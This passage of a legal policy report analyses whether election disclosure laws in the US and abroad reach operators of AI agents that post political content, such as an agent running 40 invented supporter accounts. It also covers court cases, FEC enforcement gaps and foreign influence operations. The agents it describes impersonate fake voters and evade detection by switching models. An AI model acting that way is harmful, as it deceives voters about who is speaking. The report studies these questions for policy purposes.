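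The operator probably doesn't need to win that argument. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, has interpreted online election advertising to mean messages that have, or would normally have, a placement cost, which excludes ordinary free posts. Canada therefore reaches much the same result as the United States, and a party's unpaid posts don't need the notice either.

Stéphane Perrault, Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, recommended in 2024 that electoral messages generated or manipulated by AI carry a label. Like the American AI labels, this label wouldn't identify the operator.

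Australia's Commonwealth Electoral Act comes closer to covering the operator. It requires electoral ads to carry an authorisation, including the name and town of the person responsible, when someone has paid for all or part of their production or distribution. American and British rules deliberately exclude production costs, but in Australia the $60 subscription could trigger this requirement.

The operator could argue that an ordinary social media post isn't an "advertisement", or that the Act assumes a person approved the ad's content and this operator approved none of it. The second argument seems weak, because it would reward people for not checking the content, but the Act's wording gives it some support. The position is simpler for parties, candidates and other campaigners with disclosure duties, because their electoral messages need an authorisation even when nobody has paid for them.

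Brazil regulates the accounts themselves. Under its 1997 elections law, as amended in 2017, individuals may campaign online if they don't pay to boost their posts, but nobody may publish electoral content from an account registered to disguise their identity. The law also forbids using digital tools that the platform doesn't provide, even free ones, to alter the reach of electoral messages. An operator who registered 40 accounts in the names of invented supporters would break the identity rule regardless of what the posts cost. Parties and candidates must report the addresses of their sites and accounts to the electoral courts, so the authorities have a list to check.

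In 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court added AI rules that require labels on AI-made images and sound, ban deepfakes, and forbid campaigns from using chatbots that simulate a conversation with the candidate or another real person. An agent posing as an imaginary nurse doesn't impersonate a real person, so the older rule on false identities is more useful here.

### The standing example abroad

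The table assumes that the candidate is running for the national legislature in each place and that nobody pays a platform to promote the posts.

| Place | One person runs the agent | A party runs the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No label | No label, but limits on targeting |
| United Kingdom | No imprint | Imprint on posts seeking votes |
| Canada | Probably no notice | No notice |
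| Australia | Unsettled, because production costs count | Authorisation needed |
| Brazil | Illegal if the accounts use false identities | Same ban; party must report its accounts |

The British approach covers unpaid posts by organisations without putting any duty on ordinary users, but an organisation can benefit from an individual's exemption. A party member who sets up an agent at home without being asked does not need to put an imprint on its posts. If the party asks for the posts, they need an imprint because the member is publishing on the party's behalf. The posts would look the same in both cases, and the only evidence of the request might be a conversation that neither person has a reason to disclose.

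## How much disclosure does the US Constitution allow?

Congress could require much more disclosure from people who run political AI agents than it does now, but it probably couldn't require every political post to name its source. The First Amendment protects some anonymous campaigning, so Congress would also struggle to copy Brazil's ban on electoral posts from accounts with false identities. The Supreme Court has been more willing to let governments reveal who pays for campaign messages. It is hard to say whether the Court would protect the anonymity of the operator in the running example, because the operator spends only $60 a month, enough for 300 flyers at 20 cents each, but the agent writes as much as seven full-time staff.

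### The public's interest in who pays

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court struck down FECA's limits on campaign spending but upheld its disclosure rules. Unlike spending limits, disclosure rules don't reduce how much people can say. The Court accepted three reasons for requiring disclosure: informing voters, deterring corruption and detecting illegal contributions.

Courts test disclosure laws under exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show a "substantial relation" between the requirement and a "sufficiently important" interest. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court explained that the interest must be strong enough to justify the actual burden on speakers. Laws that restrict political speech more severely face strict scrutiny, a harder test that requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it.

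In its 2010 case, Citizens United objected that a spoken disclaimer would take up four seconds of each ad. The Supreme Court upheld the disclaimer because the public has an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate. It also held that independent spending doesn't corrupt candidates. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *Worley v. Florida Secretary of State* (2013) that, together, these holdings mean informing voters can justify disclosure even without a risk of corruption. The lack of corruption that the FEC cited in 2006 therefore wouldn't prevent Congress from requiring disclosure on unpaid posts.

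### The right to leave a name off

The leading case on anonymous campaigning is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax outside a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law banned anonymous campaign literature.

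The Court ruled for McIntyre. According to the FEC's summary, it described anonymous pamphleteering as an honourable tradition that protects unpopular people from retaliation. The Court held that Ohio's interest in giving voters more information did not justify forcing her to identify herself.

The operator in the running example could point out that McIntyre also acted independently, spent a modest amount of her own money, used a computer to produce her message and wrote as if she were several people. But she campaigned on a ballot question, not for a candidate, and nobody at the meeting would have thought her leaflets came from 40 separate voters.

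In *McIntyre*, the Court also left room for other kinds of disclosure. It called a report on campaign spending "a far cry from compelled self-identification on all election-related writings", because a report is less personal and less provocative. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately that a state might still require speakers to identify themselves in "other, larger circumstances". Lower courts have since read *McIntyre* narrowly. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, refused to extend it to radio ads bought by a group. An unpaid text post is closer to a leaflet than to a radio ad, so the operator would have a better argument than that group did.

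In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court made the general test for disclosure stricter. California required charities to give the state the names and addresses of their major donors, which for larger groups meant anyone who gave $200,000 or more in a year. The state was supposed to keep the lists confidential but had leaked some of them, according to UC Davis School of Law's *SCOTUS Invalidates California Political Donor Disclosure Requirements*. The Court struck the rule down 6–3 because it was not narrowly tailored to the state's interest.

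*Bonta* was about charities, not elections, and did not overrule *Buckley* or *Citizens United*. But SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, suggested that the ruling could also affect campaign contributions. Judges would therefore probably ask whether a new rule for AI agents covers more people than it needs to.

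### Why a rule for every post would probably fail

Suppose Congress required every online post that urges a vote for a federal candidate to name the person responsible. The FEC could not adopt such a rule itself under its own reading of FECA. The government's interest in informing voters would be important enough, but the government would have difficulty showing that a rule this broad was properly related to that interest.

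Voters would learn almost nothing from the name on most posts. If a nurse in Ohio writes "Vote for Marsh" under a nickname, few readers would learn anything useful from her legal name, but it could reveal her political views to her employer. The law would burden millions of people like her to identify a much smaller number of operators. A court that followed *McIntyre* would probably strike it down without needing to consider AI.

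Congress could limit the law to people who use AI agents, which would leave the nurse out. Courts would then have to decide how much voters gain from learning that one person spent $60. The closest cases involve very small groups.

### When the sum is too small to report

The Ninth Circuit's *Canyon Ferry Road Baptist Church of East Helena, Inc. v. Unsworth* (2009) involved almost no money. In 2004, a member of a Montana church used its photocopier and her own paper to make fewer than 50 copies of a petition for a constitutional amendment on marriage. About 20 copies went in the church's foyer, and the pastor urged people to sign. Montana had no threshold for reporting, so the state decided that the church had become a political committee.

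The federal appeals court held that the state could not require the church to report. It reasoned that disclosure was meant to show voters who financially backed a measure, not everyone who agreed with it. As spending approaches zero, the court wrote, "financial sponsorship fades into support and then into mere sympathy". But the paperwork takes as long for a small sum as for a large one.

The court also found the law too vague to cover the foyer and the pastor's remarks. Neither cost the church anything or had a market price, so the church couldn't have known they were reportable. The photocopying did have a price, but one too small to justify a report. An operator who pays for a subscription couldn't claim not to know its value. Someone who runs a free model on a laptop is in much the same position as the church with its photocopier, even if the laptop produces 60,000 posts a month.

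In *Coalition for Secular Government v. Williams* (2016), the Tenth Circuit protected a group that spent money, though it was run by one person, Diana Hsieh. The coalition planned to raise up to $3,500 to publish a paper against a Colorado ballot measure that would have given legal personhood to human embryos. State law treated it as an "issue committee" once it raised or spent more than $200. It then had to file 12 reports in seven months, open a separate bank account and list the name and address of everyone who gave $20 or more.

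Each report took Hsieh an hour or two. She even had to give the address of the post office where she bought stamps. When her house flooded and she missed a deadline, the state fined the coalition $50 but later waived it. Five supporters cut their donations to avoid being named, and one gave more because the rules annoyed him.

The court held that the public had only a minimal interest in knowing about a $3,500 campaign, too little to justify these burdens. It relied on its 2010 decision in *Sampson v. Buescher*, which protected neighbours who had raised about $2,200 to oppose a nearby town's annexation of their area. The judges asked about campaigns of $5,000 or $10,000 but didn't say where the protection ended, and they left Colorado's legislature to fix the law.

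A month earlier, in *Independence Institute v. Williams*, the same court had upheld a requirement to name the donors behind a television ad, under a different set of Colorado rules (Tenth Circuit, 2016). In Hsieh's case, the court objected to the amount of paperwork for such a small group, not to disclosure itself. It said that a group spending $200 might still have to disclose limited information.

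### Courts that sided with the state

Four people in Florida planned to contribute $150 each and spend the $600 on radio ads against a ballot measure. Florida treated any group that raised or spent more than $500 as a political committee, which had to appoint a treasurer, keep detailed accounts and report every contribution. The group objected to these rules and to the required spoken disclaimer, which would have taken six seconds of a 30-second ad.

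The Eleventh Circuit upheld Florida's campaign disclosure law in 2013. It thought most of the rules required only what a careful group would do anyway. It also saw value in reporting small donations, which together can show how broad a group's support is. Without that requirement, a large donor could hide by making many small gifts.

However, the judges didn't decide whether Florida could apply its law to a group that would only ever spend $600, because the plaintiffs' lawyer had admitted that the plaintiffs would happily spend $1 million if someone donated it. The court therefore considered only whether the law was invalid in every case, which is much harder to prove. It said that it had concerns about "truly small grassroots groups". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Wilson, 2013, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review In Major First Amendment Case*).

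The same problem was decisive in the Fifth Circuit's *Justice v. Hosemann* (2014). Five friends in Mississippi said they would spend "just in excess of" the state's $200 threshold on posters, flyers and newspaper ads. The judges noted that a single ad would cost at least $383, and they doubted that people who called a practice unconscionable would stop raising money to fight it. The friends promised to turn away a $1 million donation, but the court upheld the law. It contrasted their case with two Wisconsin cases in which trial courts had protected people who testified that they would spend roughly $300 and $500.

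The table shows how many posts each sum would buy at the price in the standing example.

| Case | Money involved | Who won | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canyon Ferry* (Montana) | Minor use of a photocopier | The church | Hardly any |
| *Sampson* (Colorado) | About $2,200 | The neighbours | 2.2 million |
| *Coalition for Secular Government* (Colorado) | $3,500 | The group | 3.5 million |
| *Worley* (Florida) | $600 planned | The state | 600,000 |
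| *Justice* (Mississippi) | Just over $200 claimed | The state | More than 200,000 |

The decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the groups that won could show exactly what they had spent or would spend, and the groups that lost couldn't. The operator in the standing example has receipts for $60 a month, or $720 a year, so it would have better evidence of its spending than the plaintiffs in Florida or Mississippi had.

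### Would courts count dollars or posts?

None of these judges had to consider a speaker who could publish millions of messages for $3,500. If they considered only the amount spent, the operator would have a strong case against any burdensome reporting rule. The Ninth Circuit said that Montana's rules existed to reveal financial backing, and someone who spends $60 has very little of it to reveal.

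The government could reply that money was never the only consideration, since the Tenth Circuit said that the public's interest depends "in part" on how much a group raises or spends. In the past, spending was a reasonable guide to how much a group could say. Software can now write the agent's 60,000 monthly posts for $60, whereas people would charge between about $25,000 and $290,000 at the wages used earlier to compare costs. Although the posts no longer have a market value that high, the difference shows how poorly the price measures the scale of the campaign.

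A second argument is that disclosure would tell voters who is behind the posts, which is more important than the amount spent. The Eleventh Circuit valued disclosure partly because it shows the breadth of support for a cause. Forty invented supporters give a false impression of that breadth, and disclosing that one person runs them all would correct it. The Fifth Circuit quoted another court's view that people increasingly judge a message by its source because they see so many messages.

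The burden may also be smaller than it was for Hsieh. An agent can easily add a line of text to every post, and it could probably complete a simple form. But in *McIntyre* the Supreme Court emphasised the risk of retaliation, and automation doesn't make an operator's employer or neighbours less likely to retaliate after seeing the operator's name.

Congress would have the best chance of success if it wrote a volume threshold into the law instead of asking judges to read volume into a spending threshold. In *Buckley*, the Court left the choice of reporting thresholds to legislators unless a threshold was "wholly without rationality". Federal rules already use a volume threshold for mail. One for posts would be new, and *Bonta* may have made judges less deferential, but it would at least address the volume of posts that makes agents different.

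The ballot-measure cases also don't settle how much disclosure is allowed in candidate elections, on which the Ninth Circuit expressly took no position. There, the government can also argue that disclosure helps it detect illegal contributions, although that argument is weaker when the agent's operator has never dealt with the campaign.

### Whose speech is an agent's post?

The operator can rely on these cases only if the posts count as someone's protected speech. They may count even though software isn't a person with constitutional rights, because a person uses the software to communicate. *I Smell a Bot* concludes that courts would probably treat a bot's output as the speech of whoever set the parameters that produced it. McIntyre's leaflets on school taxes were likewise her speech, even though a printer produced them.

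That reasoning is strongest when the operator has a message in mind. Under a test the Supreme Court uses for unusual forms of expression, the speaker must intend a particular message that the audience is likely to understand. An operator who tells an agent to help a Senate candidate intends to say that people should vote for that candidate, and "Vote for Marsh" is easy to understand. The restaurant owner whose booking agent endorsed Marsh intended no such message, and so would have little basis to claim that a label on the post interfered with their own speech.

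*I Smell a Bot* points out that an operator who tells a court that the posts are protected expression admits to some control over them. The operator will then find it much harder to argue that the software acted alone and that the operator isn't the sponsor.

A ruling by a federal trial court in Florida gives some support to the view that AI output may not be speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

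That ruling is weak authority against a political operator. It was an early decision by one trial judge, and the company had not instructed its chatbot to deliver a particular message to the boy. An operator who orders an agent to campaign has a much stronger free-speech claim. Even if the operator had no claim, voters might have a right to receive the posts. A disclosure rule would interfere with that right less than a ban, because people could still read everything the agent wrote.

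### The risk of unmasking people

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcing a bot-labelling law could make people give up their anonymity, even if the label says only "this account is automated". Such a label seems to avoid the problem in *McIntyre* because it doesn't name anyone. But if someone accuses an anonymous account of being an unlabelled bot, the person behind it may have to prove that they are human, even if they have never used a bot. The easiest way to do that is often to reveal their identity.

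AI agents make this objection stronger because their writing is hard to distinguish from a person's. More people will come under suspicion, and opponents could report an account just to find out who owns it. A law could reduce the risk by requiring the accuser to produce evidence first and by keeping any identity check confidential. But the donors' names in *Bonta* leaked even though California had promised to keep them confidential.

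*I Smell a Bot* nevertheless concludes that California's bot law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. It suggests expanding the commercial part of the law so that the state doesn't appear to be targeting political speech. This change might help in court, but it wouldn't protect anonymous campaigners from mistaken accusations.

### The case against wider disclosure

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, objects to compelled disclosure even when it works as intended. According to Hacking But Legal, he argues that courts should be more suspicious of forced attribution in politics than in commerce. A rule that makes a shampoo company identify its ads doesn't expose anyone to retaliation for their political beliefs. He also warns that officials would enforce political disclosure rules selectively against speakers they dislike.

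The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes many campaign finance rules, emphasises the burden on small speakers. It represented Hsieh's coalition under its former name, the Center for Competitive Politics. Its *CSG v. Williams Brief in Opposition* (2016) weighed the "concrete burdens" of Colorado's law against the state's minimal interest in a think tank that raised and spent less than $3,500. Allen Dickerson, the coalition's lead lawyer, later became an FEC commissioner and was one of the four who explained why the agency dismissed the Correct the Record case.

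Supporters of disclosure reply that naming a payer is different from judging what the payer says. Ohio lost a later case over a law that banned false campaign statements and had a state commission rule on whether statements were true. Hacking But Legal, which proposes making some hidden sponsorship a crime, would let officials open an investigation only if they had evidence of a transaction, such as a payment or a contract, and not just because a post was offensive or popular. Disclosure rules also differ in this way from laws against deceptive AI content, such as the one a California judge struck down in 2025.

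The reply answers the concern about censorship better than the concern about selective enforcement. Officials can still choose whose payments to investigate, so they can use a disclosure law against political opponents even if the law never mentions anyone's opinions. The newsletter's own account of the Foreign Agents Registration Act shows how that can happen. In 2025, the Justice Department narrowed criminal enforcement of that law, and later that year a presidential memorandum directed investigators towards nonprofits and American citizens with foreign ties.

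Requiring proof of a transaction also works better for large operations than for small ones. If a PAC pays an agency $50,000, contracts and bank records will show what the money was for. The record of a $60 software subscription doesn't show what the software was for, so investigators would again have to examine speech, by reading the posts or the agent's instructions.

### Which rules would be safest?

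A rule for agents run by political committees would be the easiest to defend. Committees already put disclaimers on their websites and bulk emails, so requiring the same notice on an agent's unpaid posts would add little work and tell voters something useful. The main risk is that the rule would also cover very small groups, since two friends who pool $1,200 can count as a committee. *Sampson* and Hsieh's case suggest that Congress should require only a simple notice or a short form from such groups, instead of the full set of duties.

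Congress could probably also require disclosure from anyone who pays others to run political agents, whether or not the payer is a committee. *Citizens United* supports telling voters who is behind independent spending, and someone who spends $50,000 on hidden accounts has little in common with McIntyre. A spending threshold well above $3,500 would avoid the sums for which disclosure laws have had the most trouble in court. But it would also miss cheap operations, so Congress might also require disclosure above a certain number of posts or accounts.

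Disclosure rules that cover all automated accounts are the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Hasen (2020) argues in *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* that people who use bots and other new technology to influence voters should have to disclose their true identities and the sources and amounts of their spending. If that requirement applied to everyone, it would cover a volunteer who uses an agent to post their own opinions from a single account. A rule that required automated accounts to carry a label but not a name would be easier to defend, provided the law protected people from having to reveal their identities to prove they were human.

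A narrower rule could cover anyone who uses software to run many accounts as different invented people, including the operator in the standing example. It would not cover the nurse with a nickname or the volunteer with one account. A court could reasonably see the rule as a response to a false impression of how many people are speaking, rather than an attack on anonymity. The operator would still argue that McIntyre, too, signed her leaflets as if they came from more than one person.

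## Who enforces the rules, and can a hidden operator be found?

The FEC enforces federal disclosure law in civil cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute people who break it deliberately. Neither is likely to find the operator in the standing example. The FEC couldn't open any investigations during the 2026 midterm campaign. Campaign finance cases also usually start from payments and contracts, and an operator who pays $60 a month leaves few of either. The companies that supply the AI model and host the accounts have a better chance of noticing the operation, but they enforce their own rules and don't have to explain their decisions to voters.

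### An agency without a quorum

The FEC lost its quorum when Allen Dickerson's resignation took effect on 30 April 2025, leaving three commissioners. President Trump had removed Ellen Weintraub three months earlier, though she and some members of Congress dispute the dismissal. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left in October 2025, and the only commissioners since then have been two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

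The staff still reviewed campaign reports, accepted complaints and recommended which ones to pursue, according to Broussard (2026), in *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*. But the commissioners couldn't resolve enforcement cases, adopt rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits. An internal procedure lets a depleted commission approve minor items such as educational guides. Even that power may have lapsed because, as Garrett notes, a motion fails under the procedure if all its supporters belong to one party.

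Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting by December 2026, and nearly a third were approaching the five-year limit for civil penalties. A voter's October complaint about 40 suspicious accounts would have joined that queue.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026, and a Senate committee approved them on party lines on 1 December. On the evening of 7 December, the Senate voted 51–43 to consider a batch of nominations together, a step that comes before confirmation. Tupikova (2026) reported the next day, in *Senate Adopts En Bloc Resolution Listing CFTC Nominees, 51 to 43*, that the record showed no confirmation. A 7 December press release from the advocacy group Issue One, *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, described their confirmation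 as complete, but the group issued it before the Senate voted.

Stow and Woodson are probably in that batch, since Greenwood listed them among more than 100 nominees due for a vote that Monday. The Senate used a similar process in May for 49 other nominees. According to McNeil (2026), in *Republicans are about to confirm several MAGA extremists*, it adopted the resolution on a Monday, voted to limit debate that Thursday and scheduled the confirmation vote for the following Monday. The same timetable would put the FEC vote around 14 December. Confirmation is likely because Republicans hold 53 seats until Democrats take control of the Senate early in 2027.

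### What four commissioners could do

Two new commissioners would give the FEC exactly the four votes it needs to act. All four would have to agree, so any one of them could block an investigation.

A contested case needs several of these votes. Four commissioners must find reason to believe that someone broke the law before the staff can investigate. Four must later find probable cause, and if the accused won't settle, four must authorise a lawsuit. A complaint that fails at the start usually ends there unless the complainant sues the FEC, and the five-year time limit keeps running during that lawsuit. The Campaign Legal Center sued after the 2–2 split over Correct the Record and won, but by then it was too late for penalties.

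Lawyers disagree about what an FEC deadlock means for people outside the case. Garrett explains that some treat it as a chance to test the limits of the law, because the FEC found no violation, while others think it leaves the question open. A deadlock over how the internet exemption applies to AI agents would probably encourage the first view, because a PAC's lawyer could point out that the FEC had looked at similar conduct and done nothing.

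The new commissioners would also take over the unfinished rule on input costs. Woodson appears to be the lawyer who joined Lee Goodman in asking the FEC in 2023 to keep the staff and technology costs of unpaid posts exempt. A commission of four could not pass any rule without Woodson's vote.

The agency would also have fewer experienced staff. Employees who left in fiscal year 2026 had more than 321 years of combined federal service, according to an estimate in its annual financial report. Their loss matters more for cases involving agents than for ordinary late reports, because tracing an agent's accounts to a person is slower and more technical than comparing an ad with a filing.

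The Justice Department can bring a criminal case without the FEC's permission. But FECA's criminal penalties for illegal or unreported spending apply only to knowing and wilful violations that involve at least $2,000 in a calendar year. The operator in the standing example spends $720 a year, which is below that threshold. At a tenth of a cent per post, someone could publish nearly two million posts in a year without reaching it.

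### What evidence would remain?

Campaign finance investigators usually follow money. They compare an ad with the sponsor's reports, ask a television station who bought the airtime, or trace a payment from a PAC to a vendor. The standing example involves no airtime, vendor or staff, and little spending beyond a software subscription, so an investigation would have to begin with the posts.

Older bot networks were often easier to detect because their accounts repeated the same behaviour. The Regulatory Review reports that AI has made this clue much less useful, because each account can now write differently and respond to what people say. Some patterns may survive. The influence agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation mostly re-shared one another's posts, and a platform could search for groups that behave like this. An outside researcher might find the same pattern but couldn't tell from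 public posts whether the accounts belonged to one operator or to 40 enthusiastic supporters who followed each other.

To identify a person, investigators need private records.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could prove | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details, internet addresses and login times | The social media platform | One person controls all 40 accounts | The operator hides the connection or buys accounts that other people created |
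| Prompts and outputs | The AI company | The operator asked for posts supporting the candidate | The company has deleted them, or the model runs on the operator's laptop |
| Card and bank records | The bank, AI company or account seller | The operator's legal name | A $60 payment doesn't reveal its purpose |
| The agent's instructions and activity logs | The operator | The operator's goal, and whether they read the posts | The operator deletes them |

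The FEC can subpoena records, but only after four commissioners have voted to investigate. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a government agency can subpoena basic information about a customer from a service provider, including a name and payment details. Investigators generally need a criminal search warrant for the contents of private messages, and the FEC handles only civil cases. It isn't settled how the Act applies to instructions typed into an AI model. The FEC could demand the instructions from the operator instead, but only if it already knew who the operator was.

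The Justice Department can ask a judge for a warrant, but it must show probable cause that someone committed a crime. A private person can sue an unknown account holder and ask the court to make the platform reveal a name. American courts usually want some evidence of a valid claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and having argued with an account that may be software isn't enough. Journalists can't compel anyone to hand over records. In the European Union, approved researchers can get access to data from the largest platforms, but The Regulatory Review notes that no American law gives them the same right.

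Officials need grounds to suspect a violation before they can demand private records, but those records may be the only evidence that a violation occurred. A tip from someone inside the operation would give them those grounds. A PAC that hires an agency to run 400 accounts has employees, invoices and a contractor who might talk, but a person working alone on a laptop has none of these.

An individual operator probably doesn't have to include a disclaimer or file a report, so it matters less that they are hard to find. A small PAC that runs an agent from one employee's computer is a bigger problem. It must report its spending, and may have further obligations if it works with a candidate, but it leaves hardly more evidence than an individual does.

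### Foreign operators

The law is strongest against operators outside the United States. FECA bars foreign nationals from spending any amount of money on federal, state or local elections. The ban covers foreign governments and companies but not lawful permanent residents. If the operator in the standing example were a Russian citizen in St Petersburg, the $60 of spending would probably be illegal as well as hidden.

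Relying on the internet exemption is risky for a foreign individual. Exempt costs aren't "expenditures", the word used in the statute's ban, but the FEC's regulation also forbids foreign "disbursements" in connection with elections, which is a broader term. The ban applies even to very small amounts. One of the plaintiffs in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011) was a Canadian working temporarily in New York who wanted to print flyers supporting President Obama and hand them out in Central Park. A federal court upheld the ban, and the Supreme Court affirmed without writing an opinion.

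The *Bluman* court also read the ban narrowly, saying that foreigners may still spend money to argue about issues as long as they don't expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat. A foreign-run AI agent that posts "Vote for Marsh" therefore violates the ban, while one that only attacks tariffs may not.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which Congress passed in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda, covers some of what the spending ban misses. People who do political or publicity work inside the United States for a foreign principal must register and disclose the relationship, the work and the money. In September 2024, prosecutors used FARA to charge two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT. Hacking But Legal summarises the indictment, which alleged that the pair sent nearly $10 million through shell companies to Tenet Media, a Tennessee company that hired American commentators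 to make videos.

One contract offered $400,000 a month, enough to run the standing example for more than 500 years. None of the roughly 2,000 videos disclosed a Russian connection. According to the indictment, Tenet's founders privately called their investors "the Russians" while telling others that the money came from a European financier, who didn't exist. Prosecutors charged only two people, both in Moscow, who are unlikely ever to face trial.

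An AI agent could make such a case harder to bring. RT needed Americans to appear on camera and a company to pay them, which left contracts, bank transfers and incriminating messages. A broadcaster that ran the agent from Moscow would need no American intermediary. FARA's duty to register applies to people acting inside the United States, so there might be nobody who had to register.

The Justice Department's July 2024 action against a Russian bot network came closer to the facts of the standing example. The network used AI to create fake American users on X, including a "Sue Williamson" and a "Ricardo Abbott", who shared pro-Russian opinions. The department seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main law behind US sanctions, and on money-laundering law. The operators had bought American domain names to create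 email addresses for the accounts. The department treated those purchases, rather than the creation of fake people, as the violations because Russia's security service was behind them.

Two later episodes involved China. In September 2025, leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, described a "Smart Propaganda System" that built psychological profiles of its targets and adjusted its messages as they responded. The Regulatory Review reports that one dossier showed the system targeting 117 members of Congress. The documents are better evidence of what the company built than of whether the system changed anyone's mind. The public learned about the system from the leak, not from a regulator.

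OpenAI found the other operation itself. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had disrupted a Chinese effort to use ChatGPT to write posts about tariffs, AI policy and data centres for an American audience. An AI company can spot such an operation without a subpoena by looking at how customers use its model. Under *Bluman*, posts limited to those subjects would generally fall outside the ban on foreign election spending.

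### The same agent, run by an American

Most of these laws stop applying if the operator is an American working for nobody abroad.

| What the operator does | Based abroad, with foreign backing | American, with domestic backing |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $60 on unpaid posts saying "Vote for Marsh" | Probably breaks the foreign spending ban | Probably owes no disclaimer or report |
| Spends $60 on posts about tariffs from invented people | Outside the spending ban, though sanctions law may apply | Usually breaks no federal law |
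| Secretly pays American commentators to discuss politics | People working for the backer in the US may have to register under FARA | No duty to register, but spending on express advocacy may need a report |

An American operator can still break other laws, for example by raising money in a candidate's name, but posing as a nurse who doesn't exist isn't enough by itself to break them.

Courts have accepted that a country may keep foreign governments and citizens out of its elections, whereas an American operator has a constitutional right to campaign and some right to do so anonymously. But a voter who argues with one of the 40 accounts can't tell whether its operator is foreign or American. Investigators may not know either until they have the records, so they can't always tell at first which laws apply.

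Enforcement against foreign operations has weakened since 2025, though Congress hasn't repealed the laws. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The administration also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which the bureau had set up in 2017 to investigate operations like Tenet. Proposed rules to update FARA's labels for social media have not moved forward since the Justice Department published the public comments.

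The department opened an inquiry into the Open Society Foundations on the same day in September 2025 that the presidential memorandum redirected FARA investigations. Hacking But Legal describes this as a shift from foreign operations to the president's opponents. The change makes another prosecution like the Tenet case less likely, while the Brennan Center, a policy institute, still considers the foreign threat to US elections elevated.

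### What AI companies and platforms forbid

AI companies' usage policies prohibit some conduct that the law does not. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited "political campaigning" as well as foreign and domestic election interference. Anthropic had relaxed its policy the month before, replacing a broad ban on campaign content with a ban on uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters for a campaign. An agent that posed as 40 supporters would have broken both companies' rules, while one that posted openly in a campaign's name would have broken OpenAI's but not necessarily Anthropic's.

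A ban on campaigning is hard to apply to campaigns that also need ordinary office software. The Washington Post reported in September 2026 that 39 congressional candidates had disclosed paying for OpenAI subscriptions. The company's policy against campaigning hasn't kept campaigns from becoming customers, but the payments alone don't show that anyone broke its rules, because a campaign might use ChatGPT to plan a candidate's travel or check a budget. A search of the filings also finds only candidates who reported the expense under an accurate name, so it would miss any who concealed it.

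OpenAI and Anthropic have an advantage over the FEC because they can look at what their customers ask for, which filings don't show, but this only helps while the operator uses their models. Someone who loses an account can open another, move to a less strict company, or download a model and run it at home. Downloadable models are some months behind the best ones, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small one to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so an operator who switched wouldn't necessarily lose much persuasiveness.

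Social media companies generally allow automation but not deception. In 2025, X's developer policy required anyone who ran a bot through its official API to disclose what the account was and who was responsible for it. X also prohibited bots that operated its website by imitating a human user. Meta bans networks of fake accounts that mislead people about who runs them. If X enforced its rule perfectly, voters would learn who was behind every automated account on X, which is more than any federal disclosure rule would require for unpaid posts.

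Enforcement is much less certain. Meta could bar eight of the ads in Bohrnsen's experiment because advertisers submit their ads for review, but ordinary posts normally appear without review. Outsiders also know little about how many bots the platforms miss. In October 2025, members of Congress wrote to the companies to ask how common bots were and how the companies worked with federal agencies.

A platform or AI company that closes an account for breaking its rules doesn't have to tell the FEC or the voters who saw the posts. OpenAI chose to publish what it found about the Chinese operation. If it closed the account of the operator in the standing example without telling anyone, the operator could run the same 40 invented supporters on another company's model the next day, and their readers would still not know who ran them.

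## Which proposed reforms would cover an autonomous agent?

No pending federal bill would clearly require the operator in the running example to disclose anything. Several proposals would require disclaimers on posts that campaigns and PACs pay people to publish, which would cover some agents. The bills on AI deal mostly with impersonation or with artificial images and sound. The few proposals broad enough to cover an individual running an agent at home would also cover people who only use AI to help write a post.

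Three cases show the limits of each proposal. In the first, a PAC's staff use an agent to support Marsh from 40 accounts with invented names, without paying any platform to promote the posts. The second is the running example, in which one person spends $60 a month. In the third, a restaurant's booking agent endorses Marsh although nobody asked it to discuss politics.

### Wider definitions of a paid post

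The U.S. Senate's *Honest Ads Act* (2023), a bipartisan bill that expired with the last Congress, would have added "paid internet, or paid digital communication" to FECA's definition of a public communication. The FEC would have decided what counted as paid, but it could not have included messages for which the only payment was "internal resources", such as staff salaries. Posts that a PAC's employees typed would therefore have stayed outside the rules. An agent is a harder case, because a fee to an outside AI company isn't an internal resource. The FEC could have covered both the PAC's agent and this report's running example, but that seems unlikely, since the commissioners decided in December 2023 that the cost of creating a message doesn't make it a paid one.

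The bill would also have required platforms with at least 50 million US visitors a month to keep a public file of political ads from anyone who spent more than $500 a year on such ads there. The file would have shown each ad, its cost, its audience and its number of views. An operator who bought no ads wouldn't have appeared in the file.

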